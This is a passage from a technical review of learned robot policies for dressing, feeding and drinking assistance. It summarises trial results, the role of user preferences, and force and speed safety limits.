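$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 0.01\Big[\big(\mu_s(\tilde o)-\mu_t(o)\big)^2 + \big(\sqrt{\sigma_s(\tilde o)}-\sqrt{\sigma_t(o)}\big)^2\Big],$$

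where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the movements that the student ($s$) and teacher ($t$) propose. The student received the degraded point cloud $\tilde o$ and the teacher the clean one, $o$, so the student learned to move as if its view were clear.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 29 then took part in 510 trials with five garments. In each trial, the participant copied one of five arm poses shown on a screen and held it. The distilled policy ran in 425 trials, and the policy trained without distillation ran in the other 85. A trial succeeded if the garment covered a marker 80 percent of the way up the upper arm.

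The distilled policy succeeded in 57 percent of its trials, although it covered 86 percent of the arm on average. The other policy covered 63 percent of the arm but succeeded in only 1 percent of trials, because the sleeve usually got stuck soon after the elbow.

The policy did best when the arm had no sharp bends and worst when both shoulder and elbow were sharply bent. The easiest garment was a sleeveless vest, even though training never included one, and the long-sleeved cardigans were among the hardest. Stretchier fabric also helped, since it made small errors in the gripper's path matter less.

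Dressing failed mainly in two ways. Sometimes the gripper moved up and down without making progress, possibly because the person's arm was unlike those in training. At other times the garment caught on the arm after the person moved, or after the gripper rose too high or turned too early. In the simulator, a gripper that pulled too high could often still finish dressing the arm because the cloth stretched.

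### What force sensing adds

A force reading can reveal a snag that the camera misses. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, kept the vision policy and the still arms but added a model that predicts how hard the garment will pull. They trained this model on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people, because simulators don't reproduce the force of cloth on a body accurately enough. The robot then chose each movement as follows:

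1. The program sampled possible movements, some from the vision policy and some at random.
2. The force model predicted the pull from each one, using the point cloud and the last five force readings.
3. The program discarded every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons and picked the one that the vision policy rated most likely among the rest. If none was left, which happened in about 4 percent of steps, it picked the movement with the lowest predicted force.

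In 240 trials with ten new participants, the robot covered 81 percent of the arm with the force model and 71 percent without it. The average force above the limit fell from at least 0.34 newtons to 0.09. Avoiding high force also helped the robot cover more of the arm, because it kept the robot away from snags.

The simulated tests support this explanation. In them, the force model slightly reduced the covered share, from 77 to 74 percent. Sun and colleagues (2023) report that garments seldom got caught in simulation the way they did on real people, because the simulated fabric was stretchier and more slippery. With few snags to avoid, the force limit did little except lower the force.

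The force model's average error on the new participants' arms was 0.048 newtons. This was more than seven times its error on the people it was trained on, but still less than 1 percent of the force limit.

### Arms that move

Holding an arm out for a minute is tiring, and some people can't do it at all. Wang and colleagues ran a first test of what happens when the arm moves. One participant changed a joint angle after the camera had recorded the arm. The robot succeeded with three changes of 5 degrees but failed with one change of 10 degrees. It also succeeded in four trials in which the arm moved continuously by up to 10 cm either way.

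Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, designed a policy for larger movements. It receives the garment points, the part of the arm that is visible at that moment and the force at the gripper. They trained it in four steps:

1. They trained a vision policy in simulation with still arms, because their simulator became unstable when arms moved inside cloth. From more than 8,000 simulated attempts they kept 2,514 good ones and trained the policy to copy those.
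2. They ran this policy on eight real people who made eight different arm movements in three garments, for a total of 192 trials.
3. They trained a model to score progress in those trials. Half of its training labels came from an AI model that compared pairs of images and judged which arm was closer to being dressed. The other half simply favoured the later image from the same trial.
4. They adjusted the policy with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored trials without new attempts.

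In the last step, the force reading also began to influence how the network processes the image. The reading sets a scale $\Gamma$ and a shift $B$ for the visual features $F$, so that $F' = \Gamma \odot F + B$, where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The same view can therefore lead to a different movement if the sleeve is pulling hard.

The reward for each step was the progress score minus a force penalty:

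$$r = r_{\text{progress}} - 0.1\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{8}\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the force in newtons. The penalty stops growing at 8 newtons, so a pull of 16 newtons gets the same penalty as a pull of 8. During the trials, a separate rule stopped the robot when the force reached 18 newtons.

Twelve people aged 21 to 39 then tried two garments with long, narrow sleeves and little stretch. They copied six movements from a video and improvised a seventh. Of the 264 trials, 168 used the new policy.

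| Movement | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 87% | 93% |
| Using a phone | 86% | 92% |
| Receiving a bottle | 84% | 92% |
| Rubbing the nose | 74% | 84% |
| Improvising | 74% | 86% |
| Scratching the head | 73% | 86% |
| Lowering the arm | 40% | 60% |

Four of the seven movements were absent from the policy's fine-tuning data according to the main text, but three according to the appendix. In 48 trials per method with matched garments and movements, the new policy covered more of the arm than either the vision policy alone or the earlier method with a force limit. Participants rated it higher on success, force and comfort, but not significantly higher than the vision policy on coping with their movements.

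When people lowered their arm, the garment hid almost all of it, and in one failure the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. Some participants struggled to lower their arm inside the long sleeve and pulled the gripper down. The policy's training data included few such forces, because the garments used were wider or stretchier. In another failure, a participant scratching their head pulled the fabric over the elbow, and the gripper turned inwards too soon.

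In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Sun and Wang of the 2023 studies) trained a policy only on still arms and added a separate correction for movement. The policy receives the gripper's position and orientation, along with unlabelled points from the area around the person's arm. It is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. For the real robot, it learned from 210 demonstrations in which an operator steered the robot's arm.

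The correction has three steps:

1. The program finds the bare patch of arm just ahead of the sleeve. To separate arm from fabric, it spreads a value across the measured surface from the shoulder, much as heat spreads, and rejects points where the value doesn't change smoothly along the arm.
2. It matches this patch with the arm in the latest camera image and calculates how far the patch has turned ($R$) and shifted ($\delta$).
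3. It moves the planned gripper position $d$ in the same way, to $\tilde d = R d + \delta$. If the change is large, it applies only part of it to avoid a jerk.

If the forearm rises by 4 cm without turning, the gripper's target also rises by 4 cm. The gripper's planned orientation stays the same.

Nine participants tested the policy with a vest, a shirt and a windbreaker. They kept their arm still until the sleeve was on it and then made one of six set movements. The table shows the average share of the arm that was covered, with and without the correction.

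| Garment or movement | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vest | 92% | 93% |
| Shirt | 89% | 92% |
| Windbreaker | 83% | 50% |
| Up and down, side to side, back and forth, or waving (each) | 100% | 83% |
| Using a phone | 77% | 76% |
| Receiving an object | 50% | 60% |

The correction made a large difference only with the windbreaker. For the vest and shirt, the policy did slightly better without it. Each method had only 36 trials, or about six per movement, and one complete failure in six would lower an average from 100 to 83 percent. The policy with the correction covered 88 percent of the arm overall. Sun and colleagues say this average comes from all 252 trials, but that total includes the trials of the methods they compared it with. The best earlier method they tested, a general-purpose diffusion policy called DP3, covered 58 to 79 percent, depending on the garment.

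They also tested how much arm movement the policy could handle. It began to fail when the arm swung by 80 to 100 cm nearly once a second or faster. A tremor is usually much smaller and quicker than any swing they tried, so this test provides little evidence of how the policy would handle tremor.

### Is the cloth or the person to blame?

The main policies in the three largest studies covered almost the same share of the arm.

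| Study | What varied in the real trials | Trials with the main policy | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Person, still pose, five garments | 425 | 86% |
| Hao and colleagues | Person, movement, two long-sleeved garments | 168 | 85% |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | Person, movement, three garments | 36 | 88% |

These results don't show whether movement lowers success rates, because the garments differ and the later policies were built to handle movement. The studies also define success differently. The 89 percent reported in the 2026 study is based on whether the sleeve got onto the arm, not whether it reached a marker near the shoulder.

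A manikin test gives the clearest separation of the cloth's effects from the person's. Wang and colleagues ran their distilled policy on a manikin 50 times, ten with each of five garments, and it succeeded every time, so real fabric and a real camera were not enough to make it fail in the manikin's pose. It succeeded less often with real people in a similar pose. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants' arms were unlike those in training, or that people moved without noticing. Fabric may also slide more easily over a manikin than over skin, in which case the cloth would be part of the explanation too.

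That pose was easy, without sharp bends. The 2023 force study used the hardest poses and garments, and its force model recovered ten percentage points while all participants tried to hold still. Much of the loss it recovered probably came from the fabric and from contact the camera couldn't detect.

The best evidence on size and movement comes from simulation. Hao and colleagues tested their method on four body sizes and 14 arm movements, in a second simulator that stood in for reality. They fine-tuned the policy only on the medium body, where it covered 71 percent of the upper arm, compared with 61 to 63 percent on the other three sizes. Coverage ranged from 33 to 84 percent across the movements, so the kind of movement mattered more than size within the ranges they chose. Forearms were 20 to 28 cm long. The simulated limbs were plain cylinders, and the researchers acknowledge that this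 simulator doesn't model cloth on a moving arm accurately either.

The losses also don't simply add up. Without its correction for movement, the 2026 policy performed much worse with the windbreaker but no worse with the vest and shirt. Arm movement seems to reduce performance most inside a long sleeve. Lowering the arm in Hao and colleagues' study combined a hidden arm, an unusual force and a tight garment, and the results don't separate their effects.

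*Dressing in Motion* can't show how much performance drops between simulation and reality, because the policy that covered more than 95 percent of the arm in simulation was not the one used in the real world. It was trained separately, on 180 simulated demonstrations. Measuring directly how much movement reduces performance would require dressing the same people in the same garments, first with their arm still and then with it moving. None of these studies did that with real people on more than a very small scale.

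### Who the participants were

None of the learned-policy studies reports a participant with a motor impairment. In the Pittsburgh studies, the people who tested the finished policies were 19 to 39 years old, and the oldest person who supplied training data was 50. The 2026 paper gives heights (162 to 185 cm) but no ages. Sun and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their participants were younger than the people likely to need help dressing. They believed a force model trained with older people would work for older people, but hadn't tested this.

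The instructions participants received matter as much as their ages. Participants held a pose they had been shown, or made movements they had usually watched on video. Hao and colleagues chose large movements as a stress test for tremor, spasticity and changes of posture, but a healthy person who scratches their head still controls the arm and can stop. The researchers also asked people to move more slowly than usual during data collection. In both studies of moving arms, the movement came mainly after the arm was in the sleeve, so neither tests a hand that jerks away from the opening.

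These results show that a learned policy can get a sleeve most of the way up the arm of a cooperative young adult. A care recipient could differ from these participants in several ways at once. Each trial in Wang and colleagues' study meant holding an arm out for one to two minutes. Most participants had sore arms after 30 trials, and someone with a weak shoulder might not manage even one. A permanently bent elbow could fall outside the range of poses used in training. Resting the arm's weight on the fabric would change the forces, and a person who can't speak would need another way to tell the robot to stop.

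Care recipients did take part in an earlier study with a different kind of robot controller. In *Personalized collaborative plans for robot-assisted dressing via optimization and simulation*, Kapusta, Erickson and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had physical disabilities and difficulty dressing. They built a computer model of each person, searched in simulation for a plan that suited that person and the robot, and made pictures to show the person what to do. Four people came back for a second session, and all four got both sleeves of a hospital gown on with the robot's help. Four successes with individual plans are little evidence of how well a general policy would work, but they do cover the second sleeve and the people such robots are meant for.

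Clegg, Kemp and colleagues also tried to include impairment in training in *Modeling Collaboration for Robot-assisted Dressing Tasks* (2019). Working entirely in simulation, they trained a robot and a person together to dress the person in gowns and T-shirts, and varied the person's abilities, for example by weakening the muscles on one side.

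## What changes when feeding and drinking robots enter homes?

Unlike the learned dressing policies, feeding robots have already served care recipients at home. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington robot that one man used for ten meals in his own home. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cornell University robot that served two people three home meals each.

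Both systems contain trained models, but their designers programmed the movement to the mouth. The results are therefore not direct tests of policies that learned the whole task, such as those trained in Assistive Gym.

| Part of the task | Washington system | FEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a bite | The user taps the food, and a trained image model outlines it | Trained models identify the food, and a language model picks the next bite from the user's stated order |
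| Picking it up | Seven motions derived from recordings of people and adjusted by hand, with a learned rule for choosing among them | Programmed skills such as skewering, scooping and twirling, aimed by camera |
| Finding the mouth | A trained face detector | Head-tracking software |
| Moving to the mouth | Programmed | Programmed |
| Changing the behaviour | The user adjusts settings or steers the arm | A language model turns the user's request into new settings |

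### Meals on campus

The Washington robot is a six-jointed arm that mounts on a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod. It holds a fork with a force sensor, and a camera on its wrist views the plate and then the face. The user controls it from a web page on their own phone, tablet or laptop. A bite goes like this:

1. The user taps a piece of food in the camera image. The image model proposes three outlines, and the user picks one.
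2. The robot skewers the food and lifts it to a resting position.
3. When the user is ready, the arm moves to a position from which the camera can see the face. The software detects the face, and the fork travels towards the mouth in a straight line.
4. The user takes the bite and sends the arm back.

Six people aged 42 to 62 each used the robot to eat one meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. All six need a caregiver's help to eat. Five had spinal cord injuries, and one had arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints. Researchers cut up the food beforehand, and one of them ate with each participant.

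Nanavati and colleagues counted a pick-up as successful if food was on the fork at the end of the attempt, and a transfer as successful if the robot stopped where the person could eat the bite. The transfer success rate was 94 percent for one participant and 100 percent for the other five. Because any position the person can reach counts as a success, someone who leans forward can make up for an error of several centimetres.

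Picking up food was harder, and the robot succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts (75 percent), slightly below the 80 percent that the researchers consider enough for practical use. It picked up every piece of one participant's grilled chicken but only 4 of another's 17 strawberries, which were soft and slid off the fork. Pasta rolled away, and the fork pushed cauliflower florets aside because their curved tops fitted its curve. The researchers had switched off the rule for learning which motion suits each food to make the robot behave more reliably, so it used one fixed motion for everything, apart from a change requested by the participant with the strawberries.

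A care recipient with quadriplegia had helped the team list 15 things that could go wrong, including a cough just as the fork arrives. Coughing doesn't appear in the published log of the campus meals, but many other problems do. Leaving aside missed bites, users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times. Nearly half of the 47 came from one participant, mostly because pop-up windows kept covering the app on his phone. The others varied a lot. One solved eight of his nine problems, and another solved two of her twelve. (The paper's text appears to swap these two people's percentages.)

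Researchers moved the plate during three meals, once because the fork hid part of the food and the robot misjudged its depth. The force sensor repeatedly lost its wireless connection. The arm made an unexpectedly large movement during two meals, and someone had to stop it.

One problem arose because the robot's goal moved. A participant leaned towards the fork as it approached, which helped him eat, but the software had planned for the fork to travel further. It detected an obstacle just short of the planned end point and reported an error. The researchers then let the fork stop up to 2.5 cm from that point instead of 0.5 cm. They made several such changes between participants, including speeding up most of the arm's movements by 66 percent after the first meal, so the later participants used a better robot.

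Meals were slow, with a median time per bite of 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, depending on the participant. In a video the researchers analysed for comparison, a human caregiver picked up food and brought it to the mouth in one to three seconds, then had the next bite ready before the person finished chewing. Four of the five participants recruited for the campus study named speed as the most important thing to improve. But some people feel pressured by a caregiver's pace, so the right speed for a robot is probably somewhere in between and differs from person to person.

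Part of the delay depended on how the person operated a phone. One participant used voice control, so he couldn't give a command while he was chewing or anyone was talking. He typically needed 22 seconds to select a piece of food, compared with about 6 for people who could touch the screen. Training a policy on simulated people would not normally account for this difference.

### Ten meals in one home

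Jonathan Ko, who took part in the campus study and co-authored the paper, then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He is paralysed by an injury near the top of the spinal cord and controls his devices with a joystick in his mouth. He ate in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on the other two, because he can't sit up for consecutive days.

The bed's tilt and height varied, as did the care recipient's position on it. Plates stood at different heights, and the distance from camera to plate changed by about 10 cm between meals. His laptop and joystick left so little space around his face that he compared the arm's task to threading a needle. The distribution of goals therefore changed from meal to meal, even though the robot served the same person.

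Ko dealt with much of this variation himself. Before each meal he checked the arm's main positions and adjusted them for the plate, the bed or the computer. Light from lamps and windows sometimes interfered with the face detector, and once, reflections from his forehead caused false detections until a caregiver put a cap on his head. When the detector remained unreliable, he steered the fork to his mouth himself because he didn't want it to approach his eyes automatically. At first this took many separate movements, but he then found a resting position from which turning one joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth, so he needed only one button.

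The robot fed him at all ten meals. Without his help, it delivered at least 80 percent of the bites in six meals and picked up at least 80 percent in five. On campus, it had delivered all of his bites, but he had no manual control to fall back on there, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. A screw hole in the camera's casing, damaged in transit, caused the robot to miss some of the food. An error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the camera's angle shifts the fork by 5 mm over 10 cm, enough to make food roll away.

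Ko's one unmet preference was for the fork to come from below his eyeline, which no combination of settings achieved. In the notation used earlier, he could adjust the point $p$ but not the direction $d$.

Ko used the robot to eat while watching television, while dining with a caregiver and while a caregiver did laundry. He couldn't eat while working, because the robot needed his attention and he can't dictate text while chewing. An occupational therapist judged that he went from dependent at meals to needing only supervision. But researchers set up the robot before each meal, and Ko expected caregivers would rather feed him themselves if setup took too long.

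### What care recipients asked for

Before finishing FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues spoke to 19 care recipients aged 20 to 62 with conditions including cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and muscular dystrophy. Two care recipients who helped design the system as community researchers also took part. In 90-minute video calls, participants watched clips of a robot feeding people in different situations and discussed what they would need from it.

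Participants made 46 types of request, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. Some requests conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it got close to their head, while another has a tracheostomy (a breathing tube in the neck) and has to eat slowly. One person wanted the robot to choose the bites during conversation, while another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting would take away control. One person whose condition is progressing pointed out that the robot would need regular updates.

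By the researchers' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types and the Washington system 17. The comparison somewhat favours FEAST because the list came from FEAST's design study and includes drinking and mouth wiping, which the Washington system wasn't built for. FEAST still can't handle finger food, respond to eye gaze or learn someone's preferences over the long term.

### How a user changes FEAST

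FEAST's skills are behaviour trees, which are programmed charts of steps and conditions. Some steps have settings that a user can change. For picking up a bite, for example, the speed can be low, medium or high, and the robot can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before continuing by itself. A user changes these settings by speaking or typing:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the request into specific edits to the behaviour trees. If it names a step or setting that doesn't exist, the program asks it to try again, up to three times.
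2. The program checks that each new value is within its permitted range. The user can also add a step, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat of the arm.
3. The language model writes a short summary of the changes for the user.

The language model therefore never controls the arm directly. This prevents many strange movements, but an edit may still not match the request. Aimee Whitneck, one of the two community researchers, wanted to press a button to end a sip but have the robot detect the end of a bite by itself. The language model applied the button to the fork and the face wiper as well. It took five requests and two questions to get the right combination, because the edits kept affecting the wrong tools.

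The summaries can be wrong too. An occupational therapist who hadn't helped develop FEAST tested it on ten scenarios of their own. In one, the therapist asked the robot not to wait for a signal before delivering a bite. The language model instead removed a confirmation page and incorrectly stated in its summary that the robot would now feed automatically. The therapist found the mistake only after asking whether a signal was still necessary. The therapist gave FEAST full marks for personalisation and preferred the adjusted version in all ten scenarios, but was acting out imagined needs.

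Users can also invent gestures. They record three to five examples of the new gesture and three to five of other movements, and the language model writes a small program to tell the gesture from the others. In a test with eight gestures, these programs scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for programs without personal settings. Three people without mobility limitations took part, imitating restricted movement while strapped into a wheelchair. Scores may be lower for someone whose movements vary from hour to hour.

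### Six meals with two people

In January 2025, FEAST served Whitneck and the other community researcher, Benjamin Howe, in their own homes. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and prefers to lean forward for a bite. Howe has a spinal cord injury, can move his neck very little and needs the food placed inside his mouth. Each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with company.

The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87 percent) and delivered it in 70 of 76 (92 percent). Both people finished their food or ate until they were full. Experimenters intervened 18 times and classed 15 of these as hardware or web page problems, such as a network fault that blocked commands, so most had little to do with the goal at the mouth.

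One of the others did concern that goal. In its outside-mouth mode, FEAST had to keep tools at least 7 cm from the mouth, but Whitneck needed them within 6 cm. A person who can't lean the extra centimetre doesn't get the food. An experimenter had to change the limit because Whitneck's goal was outside the range that the designers had considered.

Whitneck and Howe wanted the robot to behave differently when they had company. Whitneck's companion sat on the far side of the robot, so Whitneck asked for the arm to retreat after every bite. Howe's companion sat opposite him, and he sometimes forgot that the robot was there. Instead of using the usual open-mouth signal, he chose to hold his mouth open for five seconds so that talking wouldn't bring the cup. Whitneck kept the usual signal because it required opening the mouth wider than talking does.

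Some preferences also depended on the food. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but FEAST had only one dipping depth setting, which had to be changed between bites.

The results from the six meals do not reflect all the difficulties. For each new setting, experimenters entered the table height and expected head position, and adjusted the camera positions for viewing the plate and the face. They also abandoned another meal with Howe because the arm fell, probably after a drop in voltage. On a scale from 0 to 100, Whitneck's average workload was 22 and Howe's was 7, compared with a reference value of 37 from other studies. The researchers acknowledge that the robot may have been easier for both users because they had spent more than two years helping to develop it.

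### Drinking and mouth wiping

Earlier drinking robots had people drink from the rim of a cup, and some relied on a particular cup colour or started with the cup already in the gripper. FEAST picks up a mug by an adjustable handle with a printed marker and brings a silicone straw to the person's mouth. The robot doesn't have to tilt the mug, because the person controls the flow by sucking. This removes one of the hardest parts of the drinking goal, but only for people who can use a straw.

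The robot delivered 15 of 16 drinks successfully. This is encouraging, but the long-run success rate could be much lower. If the true rate were 80 percent, the robot would do at least this well about one time in seven. The robot failed to pick up the mug four times in the first meal because the marker was damaged, then succeeded in all 12 attempts after the researchers replaced the marker.

The end of a sip was harder to detect than its beginning. By default, the user nods when finished. When Whitneck leaned forward to reach the straw, the software registered the dip of the head as a nod, and the robot pulled the drink away too soon. The straw was in the right place but the timing was wrong, and switching from the nod to a button solved the problem.

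FEAST holds a soft cloth near the user's mouth, and the user wipes by moving against it. All five attempts succeeded by the researchers' measure. Someone who can't move their head would need the robot to do the wiping, which FEAST can't do. Howe chose to end a wipe by holding his head still, but the cloth blocked his view of the screen, so he couldn't check what the robot was waiting for. He suggested a small display on the gripper.

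### Asking the person

FEAST relies on people to tell it what they want, which was hard work at first and then got easier. According to the published log, Whitneck sent the robot 13 requests and questions during the first meal and three in each of the later two. Howe sent six, four and then three, and created a new gesture in each of his last two meals. The experimenters carried settings over from the first meal, which probably saved both users a lot of repetition. The two users also asked the experimenters 20 questions, partly because the page for questioning the robot wasn't always available.

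Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compared the effort required by three ways of asking people about their preferences. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching and placing objects in a kitchen. A human operator controlled the robot's arm, while its driving and messages were automatic. The researchers deliberately left out feeding, so their results apply only to the effort of expressing preferences about speed, distance and notifications.

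| Method | What the person did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Paired comparisons | Picked the better of two versions, again and again | Stopped after 30 min |
| Free comments | Said or typed what they thought of each phase | 6 min 16 s on average |

Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical. With $m$ versions of the robot's behaviour there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so 18 versions produce 153. Participants compared about 41 pairs in half an hour, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

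The free comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model turned them into rules as follows:

1. It combined the comments with the person's medical background and sorted the information into categories that occupational therapists use, such as physical abilities, beliefs and surroundings.
2. For each robot setting, it wrote a default, any exceptions and the reasons for them. Someone who dislikes being approached from the left might get a medium distance by default and a larger one on that side.
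3. It converted these into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting.
4. The program ran the whole process ten times. A second language model scored each set of trees for clear questions, distinct branches and complete paths, with up to 5 points for each, and the program kept the highest-scoring set.

With three settings, a perfect score is $3 \times 3 \times 5 = 45$. The second model scores only the structure, so a well-structured tree that sends the robot to the person's weak side could still get all 45 points. Shankar and colleagues also had occupational therapists review the rules, and report that the therapists considered them safe and true to the users' preferences.

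Free comments were clearly less tiring than paired comparisons, but their advantage over the questionnaire was smaller. They took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, and participants rated them less mentally and physically demanding, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to one participant who had just completed the paired comparisons and was exhausted. A short questionnaire may therefore be enough for preferences the designer already knows about. Free comments are more useful for preferences nobody thought to ask about, such as Ko's dislike of a fork at eye level.

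### Predicting from ability

A robot could ask people fewer questions by predicting their needs from their physical abilities. *GRACE* (2025) represents a user's functional abilities as an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar users, so the robot can apply what it learned with earlier users to someone new. Jenamani and colleagues cite it as an example of adapting from limited information. The new user would have little to do if a therapist has already assessed their abilities.

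This kind of prediction suits the parts of the goal that depend on the user's body. For instance, a user with limited neck movement probably needs the robot to place food inside the mouth. FEAST also accepts only head positions within each user's range of motion, but experimenters enter that range by hand.

Many of Whitneck and Howe's requests would be hard to predict from their abilities. Whitneck's wish for the arm to retreat, for example, depended on having company. Even the person who has to eat slowly because of a tracheostomy might want the arm to move fast while it is still over the plate. A prediction can provide sensible starting values, but the person must still be able to correct them.

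### Learning from outcomes

The robot can also learn from whether its own attempts succeed, without asking anything. The Washington system includes a method for this that Gordon, Meng and colleagues published in 2020 under the title *Adaptive robot-assisted feeding*. Its input is a list of numbers, $\phi$, that a trained network computes from an image of the bite. For each of the seven pick-up motions $a$, the method calculates a score. In the standard form of the algorithm, called LinUCB, the score is

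$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\theta_a^{\top}\phi + \alpha\sqrt{\phi^{\top}A_a^{-1}\phi}.$$

The first term predicts how well the motion will work on this bite, using weights $\hat\theta_a$ learned from earlier attempts. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by $\alpha$. The matrix $A_a$ records the bites the robot has already tried with this motion, so the bonus shrinks with experience. The robot uses the motion with the highest score, checks whether it got the food, and updates $\hat\theta_a$ and $A_a$ for that motion.

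If all bites look alike, $\phi$ can be a single 1, and the score becomes

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{attempts}+1}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 (an invented value), a motion that has picked up 4 strawberries in 17 attempts scores $0.22 + 0.12 = 0.34$. A motion that the robot has never tried scores 0.5, so the robot would try that one next. It would have switched much earlier, since a single failure lowers a new motion's score to 0.35.

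The person gives no instructions but has to put up with failed bites, and a robot with seven motions can waste several strawberries before it finds a motion that works. That was presumably part of why Nanavati and colleagues switched the learning off on campus. They don't report separate results for the learning from Ko's home, so neither study shows how much it helps over a real meal. The participant with the strawberries instead asked the researchers for a different motion, which was quicker.

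Trial-and-error learning is acceptable when a robot is picking up food from a plate, because a failed attempt wastes only a piece of fruit and a camera can check whether there is food on the fork. At the person's mouth, a bad attempt can hurt or frighten them, and the robot has no reliable way to measure pain or fright.

### How much should the robot decide?

The main argument for automatic adaptation is that it saves the user effort. Each confirmation takes longer for someone who has to finish chewing before speaking than for someone who can tap a screen. One campus participant forgot to send the arm away and sat with the fork at her mouth for about a minute. At Whitneck's social meal, the robot was set to continue after 100 seconds, and Whitneck kept watching the countdown instead of talking. Whitneck wanted a longer wait next time, but 100 seconds is the longest setting given for FEAST's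 pick-up timer. Whitneck also suggested that the system propose settings for a new situation, so that the user would only have to correct them.

User control matters most for preferences that a camera can't detect, such as Whitneck's wish to keep the arm out of a companion's way. It also helps when the robot measures the goal badly, as Ko found when the light disrupted the face detector. He still controlled the last few centimetres of the movement himself and called the experience "weirdly empowering", although he expected a meal to take three times as long.

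The two approaches worked best together. Ko used manual control to find an arm position that made the rest nearly automatic. But when the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that". It seems reasonable for the robot to measure positions and suggest settings, while the person chooses its speed, timing and how close it comes, and can steer it to the mouth manually when the measurements fail. In simulation, too, robots coped badly with preferences unlike those they had trained on, so the person should be able to undo a robot's wrong guess easily.

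All of this evidence comes from people who could give instructions. The home users and campus participants operated phones, tablets or computers, and Shankar and colleagues accepted only people who could view videos and give feedback in English. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to notice that a setting is wrong, let alone change it. A caregiver then has to adjust the settings, but can't feel whether the fork went too far into the person's mouth.

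## What can keep a wrong goal from causing an injury?

Most goal errors are harmless. If a spoon stops 5 cm short of the mouth, the person misses a bite, and if a sleeve misses the hand, dressing takes a minute longer. An injury occurs only if the robot keeps pushing, pouring or pulling towards a goal that is wrong for this person at this moment. Safeguards act at this point. They don't correct the policy, but they can limit the damage from its mistakes.

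### From error to injury

In feeding, a spoon aimed at the wrong point can hit the lips, the teeth or an eye. It can also reach the right point at the wrong moment. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a spasm throws the person's head forward, a caregiver must quickly pull back a utensil that is still outside the mouth, but must let one that is already inside move with the head. The right response therefore depends on a difference of a few centimetres in the utensil's position.

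A drinking robot can cause harm with hardly any force. If it tilts the cup while the person is coughing or still holding the last mouthful, liquid can enter the airway, even when the cup rests correctly on the lip and tilts just as it did in training. A force sensor on the cup would register nothing unusual.

In dressing, the goal is further up the arm, so a policy that doesn't detect a snag keeps pulling. The effect on a stiff joint depends on leverage as well as force. A pull of 10 newtons at right angles to the arm, 50 cm from the shoulder, produces a torque of 5 newton-metres at the shoulder. The same pull at 10 cm produces only 1 newton-metre, although the sensor at the gripper reads 10 newtons in both cases.

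### How much force is gentle?

Feeding robots stop at low forces. The Washington robot stops at 1 newton (roughly the weight of a small apple) as the fork approaches the face and at 4 newtons during most other movements, though Nanavati and colleagues allow much more for spearing food. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a limit of 3 newtons for a fork that enters the mouth.

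The designers chose these force limits, which are not pain thresholds. Nanavati and colleagues describe theirs as far below the maximum in the standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Shaikewitz and colleagues call 3 newtons mild, but the 11 people who tested their robot were able-bodied and aged 22 to 57. Someone with sore gums might feel pain at a lower force.

*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* reports contact forces inside the mouth of one simulated head. The researchers varied the spoon's angle and depth and found that moving it straight in and straight out was gentlest overall. On that path, the force on the way in peaked at 2.9 newtons as the mouth closed. This figure is an average over all the points where spoon and mouth touch, so with five such points a sensor on the handle might measure as much as 14 newtons.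 The simulated head stayed still and had no tongue, and the researchers had not yet checked the forces against real ones. The results are useful for comparing spoon paths, but they are not a sound basis for setting a force limit.

They also show why a single force limit can't work for a whole bite, because a robot that stopped at 1 newton might never finish a bite inside the mouth.

### Limits on force and speed

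A force limit acts only after contact, and the arm then needs time to stop. The peak force is roughly

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx F_{\text{limit}} + k\,v\,t,$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the contact, $v$ the speed at which spoon and face approach each other, and $t$ the delay before the arm stops. Take an invented stiffness of 5 newtons per centimetre, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a limit of 1 newton. A spoon moving at 10 cm per second then peaks at 6 newtons, and one moving at 2 cm per second peaks at 2. Near the face, a speed limit therefore matters as much as a low force limit.

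The robot controls only its own contribution to $v$. If a spasm throws the head forward at 30 cm per second, the contact force reaches 17 newtons before the arm stops, even with the slow spoon, and the head can still push against a rigid arm after it stops.

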